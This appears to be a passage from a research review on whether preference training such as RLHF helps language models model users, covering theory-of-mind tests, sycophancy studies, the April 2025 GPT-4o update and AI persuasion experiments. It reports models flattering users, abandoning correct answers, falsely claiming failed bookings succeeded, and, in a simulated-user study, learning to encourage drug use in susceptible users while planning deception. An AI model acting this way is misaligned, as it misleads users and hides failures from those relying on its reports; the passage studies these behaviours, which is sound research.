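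Averaged over all the tests, no base model reached the children's level, while several of the larger tuned models matched or exceeded it. GPT-4 did best. The children scored low for their age on the false-belief stories, probably because they had to read the stories on a screen and type explanations of their answers.

Van Duijn and colleagues propose that tuning helps by "rewarding cooperative communication that takes into account interlocutor and context". They cite evidence that models learn most of their abilities from text prediction, and suggest that tuning teaches models to apply what they know. They compare this to childhood, when other people reward a child for communicating cooperatively, which involves taking a listener's perspective, and may exclude a child who doesn't. If tuning rewards similar behaviour, it could also improve performance on tests that require taking someone else's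 perspective.

The comparison with children is imperfect because a child who says something confusing usually finds out from the listener's reaction, and InstructGPT got no such reaction in its single-answer training episodes. Raters could still reward answers that suited the person asking, though.

The team gave base models sentences to complete and gave tuned models questions like the ones the children answered. It tried to compensate for the base models' difficulties. For example, when a base model had to explain a character's behaviour, the prompt already contained the correct answer to the previous question, whereas a tuned model had to explain its own answer. The base models still did worse, but the team thinks the test format and long prompts may have prevented them from showing what they knew.

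Comparisons between the most closely matched models give mixed support to the hypothesis. The tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Falcon model failed every question about what one character thinks another believes, while the base version did not fall far below the children, even in heavily rewritten stories. Text-davinci-003 did unusually badly on the false-belief stories, whereas a base GPT-3 of the same size beat the children on the simpler ones. But text-davinci-003 did better than base GPT-3 on the stories about white lies and sarcasm. If tuning improved perspective-taking in general, the results should be more consistent.

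### Forty-one open models

Trott and colleagues tested many more models, 41 in all, from five open-weight families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. Twenty are base models and 21 are tuned. Each model received the same 192 passages, made up of 16 versions of each of 12 stories like the one about the wine. The team compared the results with existing answers from 613 people, each of whom had read one passage.

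For 14 of the 41 models, the answer depended on what the character had seen, and this effect was statistically reliable and always in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The best models scored about 74.5%, and people scored 82.7%.

The team then tested whether a model's accuracy depended on its number of parameters, the amount of text it had trained on and whether its developer had tuned it. Only the number of parameters was a reliable predictor. On average, a model with ten times as many parameters was about 8 percentage points more accurate. The best results, however, came from the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, not from the larger models. In a separate test, several models with around 70 billion parameters scored no higher than 73.4%.

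The tuned models averaged 59.4%, and the average for all 41 models implies about 53% for the base models. This gap may overstate the benefit of tuning, because Pythia has no tuned versions and all of its models count toward the base average. The analysis by size and training data reduces this problem, and it found no reliable effect of tuning. OLMo 2 provides a more direct comparison, because the base version of the 13-billion-parameter model and tuned versions of it were all among the top performers.

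Completing a passage might put tuned models at a disadvantage, because their developers trained them to answer questions. Trott and colleagues therefore retested the 21 tuned models, putting each story in the model's own chat format and ending with a question such as "Where does David think the wine is?" Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, a statistically reliable but small difference, and the best models did not improve. The original format was therefore probably not masking a large benefit from tuning.

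This study is better evidence about tuning than the comparisons from 2022 and 2023 because it includes so many models. It still does not show that tuning has no effect, since a sample of 41 varied models could miss a modest one. Size, training data and tuning together explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy. The models could not reason in writing before answering, and the sample leaves out the strongest closed models. Results from one model family also may not apply to another. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) examined three series of tuned models and found that changes in performance varied by series and task.

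### Predicting a partner and responding to one

A model could predict what someone will do and then fail to use the prediction when choosing its own action. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind tests can't detect this failure. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others' behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to it. A false-belief question tests only the literal kind.

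They measure literal theory of mind by how far a model's predictions of its partner's actions differ from what the partner does. For functional theory of mind, they use regret, which is the reward the model misses by not responding in the best possible way. Over *T* rounds, it is the sum of

*r*\**ₜ* − *rₜ*

where *r*\**ₜ* is the reward for the best response in round *t* and *rₜ* is the reward the model actually got.

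Both measures were applied to 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, the best response is paper, which earns 1 point per round. Choosing at random earns an average of 0, so the regret is 1 per round. The table compares the base versions of Llama 2 with the chat versions, whose tuning included RLHF.

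| Llama 2 model | Correct predictions of the partner's move | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 95.6% | 0.97 |
| 7B chat | 94.3% | 0.90 |
| 13B base | 96.7% | 1.02 |
| 13B chat | 93.7% | 0.89 |
| 70B base | 96.8% | 0.97 |
| 70B chat | 92.1% | 0.86 |

At every size, the chat model predicted its partner less accurately than the base model but responded slightly better. Riemer and colleagues find this intuitive, because tuning puts more weight on interaction and moves the model away from its original task of predicting what comes next. The loss of accuracy is clear at all three sizes, but the improvement in responses is much less certain because the 95% confidence intervals for the base and chat models overlap at every size.

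Even the best chat model played only slightly better than a random player. If the 70-billion-parameter chat model had always chosen the best response to its own predictions, its regret would have been about 0.12 per round instead of 0.86.

Llama 3 70B, a newer tuned model, still had a regret of 0.24 per round even when the researchers put its partner's actual next move in the prompt. A simple program that learned by keeping a table of past results had a regret of 0.08, although it started without knowing the scoring rules or what its partner would do.

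A model can also respond well to a partner without predicting the partner's moves well. Riemer and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with checkable rewards to reason in writing. Against a partner that always made the same move, the distilled model's regret was only 0.07 per round, but it predicted that move correctly 64% of the time. It did much worse against partners that changed their moves in response to its own, where its regret was 0.91.

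Functional theory of mind is closer to what matters to a reader, who sees only the model's reply. Kwon's probe results suggest that a tuned model may represent what a user wants and still answer as though it didn't. But in rock-paper-scissors, a partner that always plays rock has no beliefs to track, and a program can beat it just by counting moves. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define functional theory of mind by how well a model adapts and don't require it to represent anyone's mental state. Lower regret after tuning would therefore not show that the model represents the reader's mental state.

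### Training directly on theory-of-mind tests

Some researchers have used reinforcement learning to train models on theory-of-mind questions. They reward the model for matching an answer key, not for giving answers that people prefer. The results can therefore show what a model can learn about mental states through reinforcement learning, but not whether it learns the same thing from human preferences.

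In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small tuned model, on three sets of questions, separately and in every combination. The model wrote its reasoning and then its answer. It received a reward of 0.1 for using the required format and 1 more for a correct answer. It answered each question eight times, and training made the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

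The model improved greatly on the kinds of questions it was trained on. After training on FANToM, a set of questions about conversations that people join and leave, its accuracy on new FANToM questions rose from 27% to 91.5%. None of the seven trained versions did significantly better than the original model on OpenToM, a set that none of them were trained on. They scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the original model when it also reasoned in writing. The version trained on FANToM also did not improve on a different kind of question about the same conversations, which asked for a list of the people who knew a fact.

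Sarangi and Salam conclude from the results on a third set, Hi-ToM, that the model had instead learned a pattern in how the stories were constructed. Hi-ToM questions range from one level (what one character believes) to four levels of belief about belief. The original model did best on the simplest questions, scoring 66% at one level and 34% at four. After training on questions with only one to three levels, it scored 73% at one level and 94% at four.

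Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, identify such a pattern in the Hi-ToM benchmark. For a question such as "Where does Nathan think Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are?", the correct answer is nearly always the place where the beans were when Nathan left, so a model can ignore Emma and Jack. This rule correctly answers 99% of questions with three or four levels of nested belief.

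Zhong and colleagues searched eight popular datasets for similar shortcuts. They asked a language model to suggest simple rules based on a sample of questions, then tested each rule on other questions from the same dataset. A rule counted as a shortcut if it was at least 20 points more accurate than guessing or always giving the most common answer. They also checked whether surface features, such as an answer's length, revealed the correct answer. Four datasets failed these checks, including ToMi and all three that Sarangi and Salam used for training.

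The researchers then trained the same Qwen model on OpenToM, which had passed the earlier check. They trained some versions to imitate correct answers and others by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. In reinforcement learning, versions that reasoned in writing were also rewarded for using the required format. Unlike standard RLHF, the reinforcement learning had no KL penalty.

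| Training on OpenToM | One character's belief | Belief about another's belief | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| Imitating correct answers | 95.0% | 77.3% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, answer only | 92.7% | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, written reasoning first | 95.0% | 87.7% | 89.1% |

Reinforcement learning with written reasoning did no better than imitation on questions about one character's belief, but it scored about 10 points higher on questions about beliefs about beliefs. Without written reasoning, reinforcement learning did worse than imitation overall. When the researchers gave the original model the trained model's reasoning with the final answer removed, the original model's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 74.7%. This suggests that training improved the reasoning, though the reasoning could also have nearly stated the answer.

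The trained model's accuracy also fell less when small changes to the stories reversed the correct answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". It fell from 89% to 81%, while the accuracy of the model that had learned by imitation fell from 83% to 66%. A model that relied entirely on the general pattern of a story would have missed most of these changes.

Some of the improvement carried over to other datasets. After training on OpenToM, the model's accuracy on ToMATO, which had also passed the checks, rose from 67.5% to 70.4%, whereas imitation lowered it to 56.8%. Accuracy on ExploreToM rose from 62% to 71%, but that gain is harder to interpret because Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in that dataset.

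These findings are compatible with Sarangi and Salam's. When Zhong and colleagues trained the model on ExploreToM instead, its accuracy reached 94% on that dataset but fell from 44% to 35% on Hi-ToM. Shortcuts in the training data probably explain much of the earlier failure to generalise. Reinforcement learning can improve a small model's reasoning about characters' beliefs if the model can't get the reward through shortcuts, although the one gain on a different dataset without known shortcuts was only about three points.

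RLHF seldom meets this condition. An answer key for a theory-of-mind test rewards the model only when it gets a character's belief right. A reward model's score also depends on features such as length, jargon and confidence, and the policy can raise the score more easily through these than by working out what anyone believes. But unlike an answer key about Nathan and the beans, raters can reward an answer for suiting the person who asked.

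### Measuring what RLHF adds

Most of these comparisons can't separate the effect of RLHF from the effects of other differences between models. Tuned models may score higher because they are better at answering in the required format, or lower because they avoid committing to an answer. Most of the studies also group together models tuned on demonstrations, preferences or both. Closed models may also differ in size and training data, and their developers often publish few details of either.

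Even the comparison between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 is ambiguous. Sap and colleagues describe text-davinci-003 as tuned with RLHF instead of supervised fine-tuning, whereas Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey describe it as an upgrade of text-davinci-002 with RLHF added. The comparison could therefore show either how RLHF differs from supervised fine-tuning or what RLHF adds to it.

As with probes, a better experiment would test the same model after each stage of training, using the same stories each time, both as passages to complete and as questions. The researchers would record the probabilities of the possible answers as well as what the model writes, and count "there is not enough information" separately from a wrong answer. If only the written answers improved after RLHF, the model might just have become better at answering questions.

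The experiment would also need control questions that don't involve beliefs. Suppose RLHF raised accuracy by 12 points on questions about where David thinks the wine is and by 10 points on questions about where it actually is. Most of the gain would then reflect better reading or question answering, and only about 2 points would be specific to beliefs. In some stories, the user should also be the one with the mistaken belief.

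To isolate the effect of RLHF, researchers have to compare copies of the same model from immediately before and after that stage. Some developers of open models publish a copy after each stage of training, so researchers don't need to train a model themselves. Trott and colleagues may already have tested some suitable models. They had more tuned models than base models even though Pythia has no tuned versions, so at least one base model must have had several tuned versions. But they did not report results separately for each stage. Rivière, Jones and Trott did part of this experiment by studying false-belief answers at several stages of training.

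## Flattery and persuasion as evidence of modelling the user

Theory-of-mind tests mostly use questions about fictional characters, but studies of sycophancy vary what the user believes or likes. Sycophancy means fitting an answer to what the user believes or wants to hear at the cost of accuracy. Suppose a model attributes a poem to John Donne when nobody has suggested an author, but to Sylvia Plath when the user thinks Plath wrote it. Since the poem is the same, the user's belief must have affected the answer, so the network must have carried some information about that belief from the prompt to the reply.

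Sycophancy is therefore relevant to whether language models represent the user, but what they represent could be very simple. In this example, the user typed Plath's name, and the network may only have repeated it.

### The first measurements

Ethan Perez and colleagues gave some of the earliest evidence in 2022. They asked models trained with RLHF multiple-choice questions in which a supposed user first introduced themselves as someone with certain views on politics, philosophy or language research. The models tended to pick the answer that user would agree with.

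In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used more realistic tasks to test five released assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. In one task, the user asked for comments on a maths solution, an argument or a poem. The assistants usually gave more positive comments if the user added "I really like the poem" or "I wrote the poem", and more negative ones if the user said they disliked the work.

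In another task, the assistant answered a factual question and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions, and the assistants sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, even when they had expressed high confidence in the first answer. Accuracy also fell by up to 27% when users suggested a wrong answer before the assistant answered, even though they said they weren't sure about it. Llama 2 was the most affected and GPT-4 the least.

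The example of Donne and Plath comes from the last task. The team took 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute correctly, and wrote 300 requests to analyse them that each named the wrong poet. The assistants often analysed the poem under the wrong poet's name without correcting the user.

### How far raters reward agreement

All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so these results could not show whether the feedback was responsible. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined raters' choices in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dataset. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. The team fitted a formula to predict the rater's choice from those labels. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained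 on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

Agreement is also the right response when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. They used Anthropic's dataset, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users who compare two models' answers, and Community Alignment collects choices from people in five countries to study differences in values.

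| Dataset | Preferred answer endorsed the claim more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Preferred answers were a little more agreeable in the first two datasets, and barely so in the third. The difference was often largest when the user's claim was valid, so part of the apparent preference for agreement is a preference for correct answers.

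Results for invalid claims varied by dataset. For mistaken claims about morals and relationships, raters in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters don't generally favour flattery. They also warn that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could learn to reward agreement even when a claim is invalid, though they didn't train one to test this.

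Raters can also choose a flattering answer without wanting to flatter anyone. Sharma's team assembled 266 common misconceptions, had a model argue for each one as convincingly as possible, and kept the best of 4,096 attempts. The judges had no internet access and were not the people who supposedly held the misconceptions. They usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Some of them were probably persuaded by a good argument for something false.

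The reward model behind Claude 2 had the same weakness, scoring the flattering reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison was rather unfair to the correction, which gave no reasons. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than flattery, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

### What optimising for reward does to agreement

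A reward model that sometimes overrates flattery does not necessarily make a policy more sycophantic overall. Sharma's team had a version of Claude 1.3 write up to 32 answers to each prompt and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best one, a method called best-of-*N* sampling. Choosing from more answers made the model less likely to adopt a user's suggested answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same reward model with a different starting model, the model became more likely to repeat mistakes about who wrote a poem and adjusted its feedback more to the user's tastes.

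Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, so Sharma and colleagues infer that text prediction and supervised fine-tuning probably also contribute to sycophancy. Text prediction might contribute because a document that begins with a mistaken claim usually continues in line with it. A network that has learned to continue documents consistently would then often agree with a user's mistake, even without feedback from raters. Sharma and colleagues add that reinforcement learning should have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly penalised it.

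Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which RLHF makes agreement more common. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief with probability *p*. Let *m*₁ be the average of exp(*r*/*β*) over its agreeing answers, and *m*₀ the average over the answers that correct the user. By the formula for the best policy, RLHF changes the probability of agreeing from *p* to

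*p m*₁ / [*p m*₁ + (1 − *p*) *m*₀]

This is larger than *p* exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. If agreeing answers always score 0.5 higher than corrections and *β* is 0.5, *m*₁ is about 2.7 times *m*₀. A model that agreed 30% of the time would then agree 54% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 2.7%. Confidence about the facts therefore gives a model some protection against learning to agree with users' mistakes, at least when the KL penalty is this strong.

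Agreement can become more common even when corrections score higher on average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 5. Corrections have the higher average, and with a *β* of 10 agreement becomes slightly rarer. With a *β* of 1, the few high-scoring agreeing answers raise *m*₁ to about 8.4, against 2.7 for *m*₀, and agreement becomes more common.

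The team tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which the user had pushed toward a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-*N* sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

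Shapira and colleagues also compared a PPO-tuned model with the corresponding model before reinforcement learning and found that the PPO version was more sycophantic. This comes closer to isolating the effect of RLHF than most of the comparisons between base and tuned models. But the increase could come from a change in how the model uses information it already had about users.

Training against an AI judge can also produce the effect. Bhattacharjee's team trained a small Llama model using a judge that scored answers for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Another language model had written the judge's criteria, some of which rewarded answers for validating the user's views. After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the criteria emphasised such a value and 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite. The team had searched for 20 values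 likely to have this effect. With 20 values picked at random, emphasising the value rather than its opposite increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

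The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The other changes involved fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

The tests before release did not catch the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and its standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a small group of users who tried the new version and seemed to like it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

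The GPT-4o episode suggests that users' ratings can noticeably change a model's behaviour, but not that they improved its modelling of individual users. Praising every business plan requires only a general estimate that people like praise. Fuelling a user's anger requires detecting it, but an angry message usually makes it obvious.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters. Someone who writes a misconception into a prompt is more likely than an independent rater to believe it, and therefore to prefer an answer that repeats it. They haven't tested this conjecture. The Chatbot Arena votes on invalid moral claims fit it, but the three datasets also differ in their questions and rating tasks.

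### When does agreement require a model of the user?

Most qualities that a reward model learns to prefer, such as length, are visible in the answer itself, but agreement also depends on what the user thinks. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters can reward agreement on both sides of the same debate. A policy that learns from such raters can't just favour one side, so it has to detect which side each user is on.

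A language model can detect a user's stated view without representing the user as somebody who has beliefs, or distinguishing the user's belief from a fact stated in the prompt. If the user writes "I think the answer is Paris", the model can raise the probability of the answer that follows "I think", much as it would copy a name from earlier in a document. Simple copying can't explain why assistants change their answers after "Are you sure?", since the user hasn't offered an alternative, but a rule of apologising and giving a different answer after any challenge would explain it.

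The requests for feedback require slightly more, because a user who writes "I wrote the poem" hasn't expressed an opinion of it. The assistant's warmer comments rely on a connection between writing a poem and hoping that it is good. Such connections are common in text, and a network could learn this one as a single association. Moving toward a user's answer may also be partly sensible, because people who suggest an answer are often right. A network that treats a suggestion as evidence about the world would shift toward it even without tracking what the user wants.

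Better evidence would come from how a model responds to beliefs that the user never states, because it can't simply copy them from the prompt. Someone who asks, "The ibuprofen isn't working, so can I take Nurofen as well?" probably doesn't know that Nurofen is a brand of ibuprofen. A sycophantic model might say yes, and a good one would explain that they are the same drug. Either reply could show that the model had worked out the mistake, if the model reliably answered differently when other remarks showed that the user knew what Nurofen contains.

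A model could also adapt to what a user doesn't know or can't check, for example by claiming to have tested a program only when the user can't run it. Or it could answer the same question differently for different people, based on indirect clues about them. As with probes, researchers would need to test the model on new wording. To attribute these behaviours to RLHF, they would also need to compare the model before and after that stage.

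Bhattacharjee's team tested whether information about the user changes how readily models agree. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and gave them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the sender. With the sender's own profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The rate hardly changed when the profile described someone else.

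The effect therefore depended on whether the profile fitted the message, not just on whether the prompt contained personal details. The models may have combined the profile and the message to estimate what this user wanted to hear. Alternatively, the right profile may have made a dubious claim look more credible, since the team had written each message to suit the person in the profile. Some of the effect also came from social content in general. Adding a long conversation instead of a profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when the conversation was with somebody else, while a long exchange about science and mathematics lowered it by 1.45 points.

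Without any profile, models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement (34.2% of messages) than with users who seemed open to it (14.0%). A model that represented the user's wishes would behave this way. However, the users signalled their openness in the message, so a model that had only learned to respond to defensive language would behave in much the same way. All 14 models were released products, so the effect of RLHF can't be separated from that of the rest of their training.

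### Training on feedback from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested directly whether feedback can teach a model to treat users differently. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round of training, the model talked to users and the researchers kept the conversations rated most positively and most negatively. They then trained the model to make answers like those in the positive conversations more likely and answers like those in the negative ones less likely. This method, a version of Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, has no separate reward model.

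Other language models played the users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. In another, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The model behaved well in almost every setting at the start, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use and violence, and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

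The researchers then made most of the therapy users give sensible ratings. A small share, as low as 2%, still rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the therapist. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice.

The model learned to treat the groups differently even though the reward for telling them apart was small. If users always rate as expected, a model that gives everyone sound advice already pleases 98% of them, and adapting to the rest adds only 2 percentage points. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the adaptation, as the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same on them as before training.

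This is the clearest case so far of feedback causing a model to treat users differently, because the same model didn't do so before training. What the model learned about those users is less clear. Williams and colleagues report that the exact difference between the descriptions didn't matter, and that the targeting also appeared when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible. This makes the result more robust, but it also suggests that the model could have learned to use any trait that consistently marked the susceptible users, even an unrelated one such as owning a parrot. The team compares the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue triggers.

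The failed bookings require even less attention to the individual, because hiding the error worked on every user.

The researchers also let a trained model reason in writing before it replied. They gave it two versions of the same therapy user, one with the traits of the susceptible group and one without. In its reasoning about the susceptible version, the model usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often planned to manipulate or deceive them. If this reasoning produced the reply, the model was choosing words to change what the user thought or did, which comes close to communicative intention. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and the team draws no firm conclusion. The model seemed to justify whatever training had rewarded, even if it had to misread the user's description to do so.

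No real person took part in the study. The researchers chose which users would reward harm and how the descriptions would identify them. They also call one of the other settings unrealistic. Real susceptible users might be much harder to recognise, or might be susceptible only on some days. Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback.

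Standard RLHF gives a model less opportunity to target individuals, because the model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer and can only learn what works on raters on average. Studies with real evaluators have found that RLHF can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to them. However, when raters write their own messages to the model, those messages may reveal something about them.

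### Weighing truth against kindness

Flattery is one way to resolve a conflict between honesty and kindness, which people also face when the truth would hurt someone. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures how language models resolve it, using Yoon and colleagues' theory of polite speech in people, an extension of the Rational Speech Act model. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks what the speaker thought of it. The speaker privately gives it between one and five stars, then picks one of eight descriptions, which are four words and their negations, such as "not amazing".

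The theory gives each description *u* a value when the speaker's real opinion is *s*:

*U* = *ω*_inf log *P*(*s* | *u*) + *ω*_soc *E*[stars | *u*] + *ω*_pre log *P*(*φ* | *u*)

The first term rewards being informative, because *P*(*s* | *u*) is the probability that the listener will work out the speaker's real opinion. The second rewards kindness, measured by the number of stars the listener will expect on average. The third rewards the speaker for appearing to have a particular balance *φ* between honesty and kindness, where 1 is fully honest and 0 fully kind. The weights *ω* show how much the speaker cares about each term. The parameter *α* controls how reliably the speaker picks the description with the highest value.

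The table shows an example in which the cake deserves one star and the third term is omitted. It uses invented numbers for what a listener would conclude from three possible replies. The last three columns give the value of each reply under different weights on being informative and being kind.

| Reply | Chance the listener infers one star | Stars the listener expects | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
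|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 80% | 1.2 | **0.20** | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| "Not amazing" | 30% | 2.2 | −0.18 | **0.84** | 1.52 |
| "Good" | 1% | 4.0 | −2.02 | 0.56 | **2.28** |

As a speaker gives more weight to kindness, the best reply changes from the blunt truth to an indirect remark and then to a lie. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to choose the indirect remark. Researchers can use many such choices to estimate the weights on honesty and kindness that would best explain them.

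Murthy and colleagues did this for two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at regular points during preference training. They tested all eight combinations of model, feedback dataset (Anthropic's or the synthetic UltraFeedback) and training method (PPO or DPO). The estimated weights changed most in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led to more weight on being informative and Anthropic's data to more weight on kindness, as expected from what each dataset rewards.

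The starting model mattered more than the dataset or the method. Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did throughout, and training on the same feedback did not make the two converge. With PPO, *φ* ended near 0.7 in all four combinations, so the models appeared to favour honesty over kindness. With DPO, Qwen's *φ* approached 1. The models' developers had already tuned them, so the study shows the effect of additional preference training, not of the step from text prediction to RLHF.

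The team also proposed that sycophancy has a recognisable pattern in which the speaker cares a lot about appearing kind, but little about being informative or about how the listener will actually feel. Larger commercial models showed this pattern when the researchers told them to make someone feel good instead of giving informative feedback. The team suggested testing the idea on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

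The theory describes a speaker who imagines how a listener will interpret each reply. A language model whose choices fit the theory behaves like such a speaker, but the fit doesn't show that the network contains a model of a listener, because the researchers supplied the listener as part of their formula. The language model could have learned from text how people politely describe bad cakes. The estimated weights do show that preference training can change the balance between truth and kindness, and that much of that balance was in place before the training.

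### Persuading individuals or people in general

Persuasion is a more direct test of whether training can produce answers that change what readers think. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with language models that tried to persuade them of a position. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

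The team used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change a participant's mind. At every turn the language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. This made two Llama models 2.32 percentage points more persuasive. It made commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 only 0.63 points more persuasive on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Supervised fine-tuning on the most persuasive conversations had no reliable effect.

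Like RLHF, the method used a learned reward model, but only to select replies, without changing the language model's weights. This reward model predicted changes of opinion, whereas an ordinary one predicts approval.

Personal information helped much less. In some conversations the model received the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it. In others, training or the reward model also used nine facts such as age and party affiliation. Using personal information added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than 1.

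Giving people a lot of information worked best. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than telling it to be persuasive. Across the experiments, differences in the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. The reward model also selected replies with more claims, and slightly fewer of them were accurate. This suggests that most of the gain came from what persuades people in general.

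Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later reached a similar conclusion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, but that after coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. If the AI's advantage had come from understanding each person better, these limits should have mattered less. Yazan (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, likewise found that an AI assistant was more likely than an expert to persuade people, even without personalisation.

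Other evidence on whether personal information aids persuasion is mixed. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a 2024 study found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while a 2025 study found only small effects. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, given personal information about the people it was debating, had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than humans without that information. Both the persuader and the information differed, so the comparison doesn't measure what the information added.

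The models may have adapted to the individual even when a profile added little, because the conversation itself can reveal what a person believes and which objections they have. In the 2025 experiments, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Some of this advantage could come from answering each person's objections, and some from the longer exchange and the additional facts in it.

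The reward model received the conversation so far as input, so it might have selected replies that suited the person. It also added about 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. Across the different instructions, each additional claim went with a gain of 0.30 points. At that rate, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the reward model's 2.32-point effect. The remainder could come from better arguments, a better tone or replies that addressed what the participant had said. To separate these, researchers could compare the reward model with one given the issue and the candidate replies but none of the participant's messages. Any advantage of the original model would come from what it had inferred about the person.

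## Ways preference training discourages attention to the reader

A chat assistant can ask users what they believe or want, but preference training may teach it to guess instead.

In linguistics and psychology, common ground is what two speakers take each other to know, believe and assume. Suppose Priya asks a colleague to send the file to Anna. He asks, "The budget?" and she says yes. He might have guessed the right file anyway, but now each knows the other has the budget in mind. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) summarises a theory developed by Herbert Clark and his co-authors, in which something enters common ground only once the speakers have enough evidence that they have understood and accepted it.

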